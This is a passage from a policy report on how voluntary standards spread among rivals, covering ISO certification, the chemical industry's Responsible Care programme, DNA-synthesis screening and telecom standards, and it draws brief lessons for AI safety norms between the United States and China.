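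None of these studies compared friendly trading partners with hostile ones. China's certificates multiplied in a decade when its trade with the West was growing, so a private standard can spread between very different political systems while they trade freely. Buyers lose this influence if governments cut the trade. In the exposure formula, halving a partner's share of trade removes three-quarters of its contribution, because the researchers chose to square the shares. They got similar results without squaring them.

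Rivalry could also weaken trust in the certificates. A registrar typically gets its authority from an accrediting agency in its own country. An American company that accepts a Chinese supplier's certificate may therefore be relying on a Chinese agency's opinion of a Chinese registrar.

### Certificates and conduct

Guler and colleagues claimed only that certificates had spread, and left open whether factories had changed. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a practice to look respectable but keeps working as before. In the study's main model, countries that published more technical research on quality and manufacturing did not gain certificates any faster, which would be odd if a certificate mainly reflected skill in running a factory. The researchers suggest decoupling as a possible reason, but admit that publications may be a poor measure of knowledge.

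In a draft paper, Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether plants certified to ISO 14001 pollute less. Several early studies reported less waste at certified firms, but they relied on questionnaires often answered by the managers who had decided to seek certification. According to the review, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, found that certification showed outsiders that a plant was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. The two studies that the review considers most systematic compared certified and uncertified plants over time, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more.

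The results may conflict partly because the plants are in different countries. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that ISO 14001's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. If so, a buyer cannot assume that a certificate means the same conduct in China as in Germany, and American results are weak evidence of how certified Chinese plants behave.

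### Responsible Care without penalties

The American chemical industry is a clearer test, because the law requires its larger plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they join a voluntary programme. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent over the 1980s. Industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between companies.

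The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, and made participation a condition of membership. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but, like the ISO standards, set no level of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", a requirement a company could meet by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

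When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's INPO had been tougher, twice disclosing its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit. A plant's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this estimate, and its improvement was how much that difference fell from one year to the next.

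Members started out dirtier than expected for their size and products. Between 1990 and 1996 they also improved more slowly than non-members. The coefficient for membership was −0.045 in the comparison of firms and −0.021 in the comparison of plants, both statistically significant. These effects are modest, since the standard deviation of firms' yearly improvement was about 0.4 on the same scale.

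After allowing for differences such as size, the rate at which non-members cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year after 1990, compared with about 2 points for members. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were still improving, but more slowly than non-members.

The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a model that controlled for every fixed difference between firms. Its estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to help than that it had done harm. They suspected opportunism. A company with a poor record could join, share the programme's good reputation and then make less effort, because outsiders would find it harder to tell it apart from careful members.

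Another possible explanation is that companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce. Members would then have improved slowly even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local regulation in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, for example, but it would not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. The method assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

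An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and reported smaller estimates. Air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the model, but the change was not significant in others. The amount of harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure is a real improvement, and members achieved it before the programme required any outside certification.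 Members may have followed the programme's advice where it served their own interests, since an accident can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to others after the industry began regulating itself. This protection may have reduced the pressure on members to improve, since each now had less to lose from a careless competitor.

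### What compulsory certification changed

By 2002 the codes no longer required much beyond the law. Government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would need a management system certified by an independent auditor. When King and Lenox's findings attracted attention that year, a defender of the programme pointed to the overhaul, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

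The new system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditors visited company headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. Members could choose a single audit that covered both Responsible Care and ISO 14001.

Outside certification does not seem to have helped the programme's members catch up, which suggests that the lack of outside checks was not the main reason the programme had failed. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and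 found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The most likely explanation is that auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, and the company chose those goals itself. A plant could therefore keep its certificate without polluting any less than its competitors.

Membership may also have brought lighter government oversight. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Audits alone provide only impartial evaluation, but King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes also need some outside power to discipline members, such as activist groups or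 the threat of regulation.

Foreign buyers can therefore spread certification across a political divide, but they have much less influence over how factories operate. To change a supplier's conduct, they need an auditor to measure it, and the supplier has to lose business if the result is bad. Otherwise firms tend to make the changes that already suit them, which in the chemical industry included preventing accidents.

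### Could buyers of AI models do the same?

AI developers also sell abroad, so their customers could in principle demand proof of safe practices. A bank can ask for a certificate before it signs a contract for a model, and a developer without one loses the sale. But many of the best Chinese models are free to download. A company that downloads one may never deal with the developer, and the developer loses no payment if the company decides against the model.

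Developers of free models still have some customers who can put pressure on them. Many charge for access to models on their own servers. Cloud providers and software companies build services on downloaded models, and their corporate clients may ask how the developer tested them. ISO 9000 spread through intermediaries like these. A developer that gives its models away to win users abroad would also notice if large foreign companies avoided those models.

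These customers would not necessarily ask for the right things. A bank wants a model that gives accurate answers and keeps its data private. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Anyone who wanted a model for that purpose would be unlikely to require a certificate. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and an audit of the developer's procedures would not cover the altered copies.

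An AI certificate modelled on ISO 14001 would have the same gap as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. It could confirm that a developer has a process for assessing risks while leaving the developer to decide which risks to test for and what result would stop a release. If the certificates made no difference, outsiders might also struggle to find out. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law made chemical plants report their emissions, and King and Lenox noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

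Outsiders can examine a free model without the developer's permission, which is one advantage such models have over chemical plants. A buyer, or a laboratory working for a group of buyers, can download a Chinese model and test it directly. For any danger that such tests can detect, buyers would do better to demand a good test result than a certificate of good management.

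## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order follow a safety norm with much the same purpose as AI safety, which is to prevent someone from causing a catastrophe with a widely useful technology. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but it can also be used to build some viruses, as a team in New York State showed with poliovirus in 2002. Many companies therefore check both the customer and the sequence before they fill an order.

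### The founding of the consortium

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry came to agree on these checks. In June 2006 The Guardian reported that one of its journalists had bought a small piece of smallpox DNA. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent misuse and partly to influence regulation before an accident provoked a bad law. The consortium relied on volunteers to run it and became inactive.

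Two proposals then competed for the industry's support. An association of five German firms drafted a code under which human experts would examine any order that resembled a dangerous sequence. In 2009 two larger companies, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed an automatic check against a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics of the automatic check objected that many firms already did better, and its backers had withdrawn the proposal by September.

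That November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron Biotech, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the German code and included expert review, so the competitors had chosen the more expensive of the two approaches. The US government published its own draft guidance eight days later, so the companies may have wanted to impress regulators.

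GenScript, which began in New Jersey but has extensive operations in Nanjing, has taken part in the IGSC from the start. The gene-synthesis company of BGI, a large Chinese genomics group, joined in April 2017, according to the IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that both BGI and Tsingke Biotech, another major Chinese supplier, were on the membership list in March 2026. Participation therefore extends across rival states, at least among large firms.

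The IGSC members' share of the market is less clear. In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five founders claimed to have 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The consortium repeated the figure in 2018, after it had taken in new members and the market had changed, so the figure is at best a rough estimate. The IGSC had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening.

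Both figures could be right if a few large firms make most of the world's synthetic genes. But a malicious buyer needs only one willing supplier, so screening 80 percent of the market provides much less than 80 percent of the possible protection.

### What members agree to do

Under the IGSC's protocol, customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the company checks their names against national databases. It then compares the ordered sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public databank. The comparison covers both the DNA and the protein it would produce.

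Software flags the close matches. A human expert then decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or investigate the customer further. Anyone who orders a regulated sequence must explain what it is for, and the company verifies the customer independently. Members keep their records for eight years and have a procedure for reporting suspicious orders to the authorities.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
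|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2009 | Common steps for checking sequences and customers, keeping records, and refusing or reporting orders |
| 2 | November 2017 | Shared pathogen database in use, with yearly updates; regulated sequences go only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories |
| 2.1 | May 2020 | Recommends screening mixtures of many short DNA strands |
| 3 | September 2024 | Closer match with new US guidance; resellers can buy DNA from regulated pathogens only if they identify the final users |

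Members must adopt the protocol to join the consortium, so the Chinese members had to accept some foreign lists. The shared database draws on the American register of dangerous pathogens and on the list of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export controls and does not include China. The consortium was slow to revise the protocol, taking eight years to produce a second version while DNA became cheaper and laboratory methods improved.

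Screening is also part of a formal international standard. In March 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, which sets requirements for the production and quality control of synthetic double-stranded DNA (ISO, 2024). The final draft, which national bodies voted on over the winter, included a clause on a mechanism for screening sequences. A Chinese company can follow an ISO standard without appearing to accept a rule written by American competitors.

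The standard mainly covers how to make good-quality DNA, so a buyer who wants proof of effective screening needs more detail than it gives. In June 2026, ISO registered a preliminary project, ISO 20688-3, that deals only with screening and related security measures (ISO 2026). Its stated scope is guidance and recommended approaches, so it may not give auditors a firm test.

### Costs and competitors

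The main expense in screening is paying skilled staff to investigate matches. Companies told the US government in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of their costs, because making DNA had become steadily cheaper while they still needed these staff. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

A shared fear of pandemics does not remove this temptation, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year and screening costs $5 an order, or $500,000 in all. Suppose also that without screening there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that one of its orders contributes to a pandemic costing the world $1 trillion. Screening then prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, 200 times what it costs. But if the company is worth $50 million, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year.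 On these figures, a company that considers only its own profits will not screen.

Companies have other reasons to screen. Supplying certain sequences to an unauthorised customer can break the law, and a scandal would damage a well-known supplier even without a pandemic. These pressures had some effect in the United States. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance with the government's voluntary guidance was widespread. Small suppliers have less of a reputation to protect, and their screening was still inconsistent in 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

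Firms that already pay for screening have an interest in making their rivals pay too. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed screening legislation that would cover the whole US market, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security charity. This suggests that the industry does not expect a voluntary norm to survive if some competitors ignore it. Large firms may also like rules that small ones cannot afford to follow, a danger that Mehta and Hopkins raise.

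### What happened when outsiders tested suppliers

Before joining the IGSC, a company must show that it can screen orders. But as of 2022, according to EBRC, the consortium did not require members to pass another test after joining. No outside body routinely audits members either, so a firm could let its screening deteriorate for years without losing its membership.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA suppliers by placing orders that the suppliers should have questioned. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the DNA, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the sample, according to an opinion article in the DC Journal. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening then in use had failed, the University of Nebraska Medical Center reported.

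These figures imply that 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped. The failure rate was therefore 92 percent among members and 96 percent among non-members, which is not a significant difference in a sample this small. Membership made almost no difference when the customer was trying to avoid detection. Implementation was weak even among firms that had adopted the protocol and probably believed they were following it. Members may still be much better at catching careless or undisguised orders, which the experiment did not measure, and the IGSC has since revised its protocol.

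More regular testing could show whether screening has improved. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes independent stress tests in which a team submits orders through suppliers' normal channels and the results are anonymised. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) adds that published information should leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

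A public list of suppliers that failed screening tests would put commercial pressure on them to improve, but it would also show attackers where to order. This limits how openly anyone can verify the norm. DNA suppliers therefore have a stronger reason for secrecy than nuclear operators do, and that secrecy makes it hard for buyers to reward careful suppliers. A certificate that states only whether a supplier passed might be a workable compromise, if the tester is independent and suppliers that fail have time to fix the problem.

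### American pressure on Chinese members

The US government has acted against BGI for reasons unrelated to its screening of DNA orders. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put two BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List over genetic analysis that it linked to the repression of Uyghurs. The department added three more BGI units in March 2023, citing surveillance and the risk that their work would reach the Chinese military. BGI has denied wrongdoing.

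Congress went further with the BIOSECURE legislation. A bill passed by the House in September 2024 would have required federal agencies and their contractors to avoid equipment and services from named Chinese companies, including BGI. It did not become law, but Congress enacted a revised version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The new law names no companies. It applies to biotechnology firms that are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or that the White House budget office designates. The Pentagon added BGI Genomics to its list in 2022. Once the restrictions take effect, researchers will not be allowed to spend federal grants on products from the firms covered.

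None of these measures requires a private consortium to expel a member, and BGI was still on the IGSC's list in March 2026, after the Entity List decisions. American members lose little by keeping BGI, because they share a written procedure and a database built largely from governments' lists of regulated pathogens, neither of which would help BGI much as a competitor.

Political hostility has done more damage to the exchange of warnings. Mehta and Hopkins observe that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage companies from sharing information about suspicious customers, even though they often need it to spot repeated attempts. Each company can still follow the protocol without sharing this information, but the protocol then provides less protection.

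### American and Chinese rules

American policy has moved from advice towards enforcement, with interruptions. The government's guidance of 2010 and 2023 was voluntary. A White House framework of 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they complied with it. Its main requirements were due to begin in April 2025, but President Trump had by then revoked the executive order behind it. In May 2025 he ordered a replacement within 90 days.

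The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will apply in full from October 2027. According to NTI, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will also send them test orders. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The IGSC lacks such outside checks and penalties, but the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would close that gap.

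China has no comparable national policy on screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, which is different from making suppliers screen every order. The two countries' companies have therefore converged more on screening than their laws have.

Mehta and Hopkins expect American purchasing power to spread screening anyway. The United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the American rule. Quality certificates spread through world trade in a similar way. The BIOSECURE law weakens this incentive for the companies whose conduct is hardest for Americans to observe. If BGI cannot sell to those laboratories, it gains nothing from a certificate that lets suppliers sell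 to them.

Chinese suppliers that are still free to sell might also be unable to satisfy both governments, unless they kept their American business and records outside China. Under the new policy, the verified software reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Nearly all screening providers are American, which gives Chinese suppliers another reason to worry about who can see their customers' orders.

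Better software can remove part of this problem. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences, and compares them in encrypted form. The operator does not learn what the customer ordered, and the supplier cannot copy the database. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers another free tool, with open code that any company can inspect. With either tool, a supplier can screen orders without showing its customers' designs to a rival country's firms. An outsider would still need a way to confirm that the supplier runs the software on every order.

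### What the shared fear of a pandemic achieved

A pandemic would harm both China and the United States, whichever country's supplier had filled the order. This shared danger helped competitors agree on a fairly demanding text and gave them little reason to exclude one another when relations between their governments worsened. Most of the world's small suppliers still did not join, and the members did not keep testing one another, although they could have done so at modest cost.

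The nuclear industry had a stronger motive to police itself than DNA companies do, because a careless operator is likely to destroy its own plant. A DNA company that fills a dangerous order may lose nothing, and investigators might never trace the material back to it. No disaster has yet forced DNA companies to confront their failures in the way Chernobyl forced reactor operators to.

Misuse of AI, like misuse of synthetic DNA, mostly harms people outside the company that supplied it. Some AI developers already vet users who want access to sensitive biological or hacking abilities, with checks similar to the IGSC's. Rival companies could probably agree on such checks because the checks rarely stop a company from selling its main product. Developers would have to sacrifice much more under a rule that required them to delay their best models.

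## Television, Wi-Fi and mobile telephone standards

A company can ignore the DNA-screening protocol and still ship DNA that works, but a television, laptop or phone that doesn't follow the local standard may not work at all. Even so, rivals have not always shared technical standards. Colour television split along political lines, Wi-Fi security stayed common over China's objections, and mobile telephony began with competing systems that later merged. The outcomes differed mainly because a separate system was cheap in television and very expensive in mobile telephony.

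### Colour television

The United States chose its colour system, NTSC, in 1953. Time's *Europe*, written while European governments were still choosing a system, described an eleven-year American monopoly on colour television, with Canada and Japan using American equipment. France and West Germany had developed alternatives by then. NTSC combines the colour signals and sends them together, and the receiver separates them. The French system, SECAM, sends them alternately, and a memory device in each set holds one until the next arrives. The German system, PAL, modifies NTSC to cancel out colour errors.

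European governments discussed the choice in an intergovernmental committee on radio standards, while France lobbied the Soviet Union directly. The French information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, visited Moscow in January 1965 with technicians who demonstrated SECAM. Time reported that France had also made trade concessions to the Soviet bloc, and that the American manufacturer RCA was sending a mobile colour studio around Europe, including the Soviet Union, to compete. In March the French and Soviet governments agreed on SECAM. The committee's votes split, and it never settled on a single system. Most of eastern Europe followed Moscow in choosing SECAM, while most of western Europe chose PAL.

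Crane (1978), in *Communication standards and the politics of protectionism*, treats the French campaign as a government's protection of a "national champion". The historian Pfeil cites the view that from 1965 a purely technical question became part of the contest between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. But France belonged to NATO, so the border between the systems did not follow the border between the alliances. Paris and Moscow also had a diplomatic motive, since they wanted to show that countries from opposite blocs could carry out an ambitious technical project together. SECAM therefore gave countries on both sides of the Cold War a shared standard, but it divided the West.

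Each side could keep its own system because television stations broadcast largely to viewers in their own country. A family in Leningrad had no use for a set that could decode Italian programmes, because the signal did not reach Leningrad. Broadcasters who exchanged programmes could convert them, and one converter at a station served millions of viewers. Where signals crossed a border, the mismatch did limited harm. East Germans with SECAM sets could watch West German programmes in black and white, or add a decoder to see them in colour.

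Manufacturers lost little either. According to Time, RCA's European competitors pointed out that only 5 percent of the parts differed between the three systems, so a factory could adapt its sets for another market without redesigning them. A separate standard could even help domestic manufacturers. *Do incompatible network standards lead to domestic benefits?* (Pargal, 1996) modelled the French decision as a strategic attempt to give domestic firms an advantage, especially in foreign markets. France and the Soviet Union expected more from their own system than from joining someone else's, like side 2 in the first payoff table when its home market alone is worth 2.5 points.

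### China's WAPI and the ISO vote

Wi-Fi devices need a common way to identify themselves to a network and encrypt what they send. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States, writes the Wi-Fi standards. Its original security method was easy to break, and the IEEE developed a replacement called 802.11i. China developed its own method, WAPI, and in 2003 ordered companies to use it in wireless equipment sold in China. Foreign firms would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to a Stanford presentation by Ellinger (2006). The US State Department objected. Tech Monitor reported that the Chinese government postponed the order indefinitely in 2004 and that WAPI remained incompatible with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

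This incompatibility would have done more damage than incompatible television standards did. People rarely move a television set to another country, but they expect a laptop to connect in Shanghai, Frankfurt and Chicago. Chinese factories also built laptops for the whole world, so a compulsory national method would have burdened Chinese exporters as well as American chip makers.

China next tried to make WAPI an international standard. ISO's approval would have given China a defence under World Trade Organization rules for making WAPI compulsory. Committee meetings in Orlando, Geneva and Beijing in 2004 and 2005 produced no agreement on combining WAPI with 802.11i. In October 2005 China submitted WAPI to ISO for fast approval, and the national bodies voted on the two methods in parallel.

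The ballot closed on 7 March 2006. *China asking IEEE appoligize for WAPI* (2006), a blog post relaying a Chinese announcement, gives 24 votes for 802.11i and 8 for WAPI, with 30 countries taking part. The Dutch magazine Computable, citing ballot documents that the trade publication EE Times had obtained, reported 86 percent support for 802.11i and 22 percent for WAPI. Some countries backed both. The figures don't match exactly, perhaps because the sources treated abstentions differently, but both put WAPI far short of the two-thirds it needed.

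The Chinese group behind WAPI complained about the procedure as well as the result. It called the ballot "unjust" and said unethical behaviour by the IEEE had influenced it, according to a Chinese government release quoted in *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) adds the charge that supporters of 802.11i had supplied national bodies with excuses for voting against WAPI. The group later asked ISO to investigate and said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. ISO let the result stand. A meeting in June confirmed it, and 802.11i became an international standard in July.

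The IEEE had campaigned for its own method, but WAPI also had weaknesses that could explain the vote. Tech Monitor noted that WAPI had not gone through open review, whereas outside engineers could take part in developing 802.11i. InformationWeek reported that the IEEE had told EE Times its offer to harmonise the two methods remained open.

After the rejection, China announced that it would keep using WAPI domestically, according to Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). In 2009 the China National Body, its representative in ISO, proposed WAPI again and stated that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard. From about that time, phone makers added WAPI to handsets for the Chinese market while keeping the international method, so buyers in China could use their phones on networks anywhere.

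An ISO vote could not force China to use 802.11i, and China refused to, at least formally. The method spread there anyway because the world's Wi-Fi equipment already used it. China also stayed in ISO after losing a vote and returned with a new proposal.

### How mobile telephony converged

Countries ran many incompatible mobile systems in the 1980s, and the phones were expensive. *The power of standardization* (Weiler, 2024), a presentation by Nokia's head of standards policy, reports growth from 1 million users in that period to 500 million under the European GSM standard and 5 billion under later global standards. Larger markets allowed manufacturers to spread their costs over far more phones, though cheaper electronics and rising incomes also contributed to the growth.

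Third-generation (3G) systems still came in rival versions. In 1998 standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea formed the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to build on GSM. A competing project, 3GPP2, developed a system descended from an American network standard, according to *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*. China developed TD-SCDMA to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. 3GPP included it in its specifications, but only China used it on a large scale.

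China Mobile, the country's largest operator, began offering TD-SCDMA in 2009, but few foreign manufacturers wanted to build phones for a single operator. Apple didn't sell iPhones through China Mobile until January 2014, just after the operator launched a fourth-generation (4G) network. For 4G, China backed a variant that 3GPP wrote into its main standard, known as LTE, so one chip could support both the Chinese and Western versions. The American company Qualcomm had already abandoned its planned 4G successor to the 3GPP2 system in 2008. With 5G, the whole industry worked on a single standard from the start.

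A separate mobile system is expensive because its development cost is spread over fewer phones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that developing the chips and base stations for a new generation costs $60 billion. Spread over 6 billion phones, this adds $10 to each. If a country with 1.5 billion phones spends the same amount on its own system, its cost rises to $40 a phone, and the cost for everyone else rises to about $13. In television, only a small part of the development work was separate, so there was less cost to spread over the sets.

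### How 3GPP works

3GPP has seven regional or national partners: one each from North America, Europe, China, South Korea and India, and two from Japan. It also has more than 850 member companies and organisations, according to the technical survey *6G* (2024). Companies join through one of the partners, so a Chinese firm can participate as a member of the Chinese partner and an American firm as a member of the North American one.

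The firms do the technical work, and *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes the process as driven by their contributions. A firm submits a written proposal to a working group, where engineers from competing firms question it and suggest changes. The chair decides whether the group has reached consensus and can call a vote if it hasn't. 3GPP bundles the finished features into releases and publishes the documents for free.

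3GPP's specifications have no legal standing until one of the partners adopts them as a standard, as IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) explains. This has a political advantage, because China and the United States can each issue the same text as a standard through their own organisation.

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2023) examines how 3GPP and similar organisations choose working-group chairs, who can influence the pace and outcome of discussions. In 3GPP, members elect chairs by secret ballot every two years, and a candidate in a contested election needs 71 percent of the votes to win in the first round. A chair's successor normally has to come from a different region and company. If members think a chair is doing the job badly, 30 percent of them can demand a vote on dismissal. These rules make it hard for any one country's firms to control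 a group, though they don't stop a large firm from gaining influence by sending many experienced engineers.

### Patents

Patents give rivals another reason to stay. When 3GPP adopts a firm's invention, every maker of compatible phones needs a licence for it, and the owner can collect royalties worldwide. In return, 3GPP's members agree to license such patents on fair terms. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* puts the 5G licensing market at $15 billion a year.

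A Chinese firm that left 3GPP would lose the chance to have new inventions included in the standard. A Western group that expelled Chinese firms would still have to pay for licences to their existing patents or design around thousands of inventions, because the next generation builds on the last. Huawei would face the same choice with Qualcomm's patents. In television, by contrast, the owners of each system could collect royalties within their own group of countries and did not need the others' markets to survive.

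### After Huawei's listing

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts the technology that American companies can share with it. Huawei was then one of the main contributors to the 5G standard. More than 600 companies belonged to 3GPP, the consortium that writes the standard, but 13 of them supplied over 78 percent of the 5G papers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Strategy Analytics* (2020). The listing therefore tested whether a government could push a leading contributor out of a standard that its own companies needed.

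Huawei stayed in 3GPP after the listing. By early 2023 it ranked first in contributions to 5G, with 43,753, of which 3GPP had approved 15,266, or 35 percent. A count from MLex (2026) still ranks it first in both 5G patents and substantive technical submissions. Its submissions on 5G security fell from 385 in 2019 to 253 in 2020, according to company data cited by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. But 3GPP finished a major release in mid-2020 and moved its meetings online because of the pandemic, so the listing may not have contributed to the fall.

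Contribution counts are a crude measure of influence. In *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), the American think tank ITIF complains that Chinese bounties reward firms for submitting many proposals regardless of quality, and it reports a study in which 3GPP was less likely to accept contributions from Chinese latecomers. IEEE ComSoc's totals for early 2023 are therefore a better measure of Huawei's effort than of its influence on the standard.

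The pattern is similar for leadership posts. Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei sent more people than any other organisation to 3GPP, to the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and to the main body for internet protocols. No company had previously had the largest delegation at all three. Huawei held more chair positions than its attendance alone would predict, but so did other large companies. Chinese participants as a whole made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees, and Westerners remained a clear majority.

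Chen (2023), in *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem*, found that the sanctions on Huawei reduced US firms' influence on 3GPP standards relative to Huawei's. This was probably because US firms were cautious about breaking the law. For a short time in 2019, 3GPP's chairs had to read out a statement on compliance with US export rules, and American engineers could not be sure what they were allowed to say when Huawei was present. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, later acknowledged that US companies had limited their participation, and it loosened the rules.

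Other firms filled part of the gap. Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracked proposals from 67 firms, excluding Huawei and American firms, through 535 meetings. Firms gained influence if their technology could replace American or Huawei technology, or if they could pass information between the two sides. Chen's dissertation also found that firms "huddled", working more with partners from their own country to avoid political risk.

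Patents show the same retreat from joint work. Koski (2026), in *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, examined 106,117 patent applications that 47 leading firms filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8 percent had inventors in both the United States and China. The firms that mixed Western and Chinese inventors most in 2010 and 2011 cut back most as such teams became rarer worldwide. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation lowered the chance of a US-Chinese team by 2.1 percentage points, or about a quarter. Because Koski measures fragmentation by the decline of joint invention elsewhere, the result cannot separate the effect of the Huawei listing from that of other causes, such as the pandemic or Chinese policy.

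Chinese and American firms therefore kept writing a single standard together but cooperated less closely on its contents. In June 2020 the equity analyst Edison Lee told the South China Morning Post that it was "too late and too expensive" for any country to develop its own 5G standard.

### 6G in 2026

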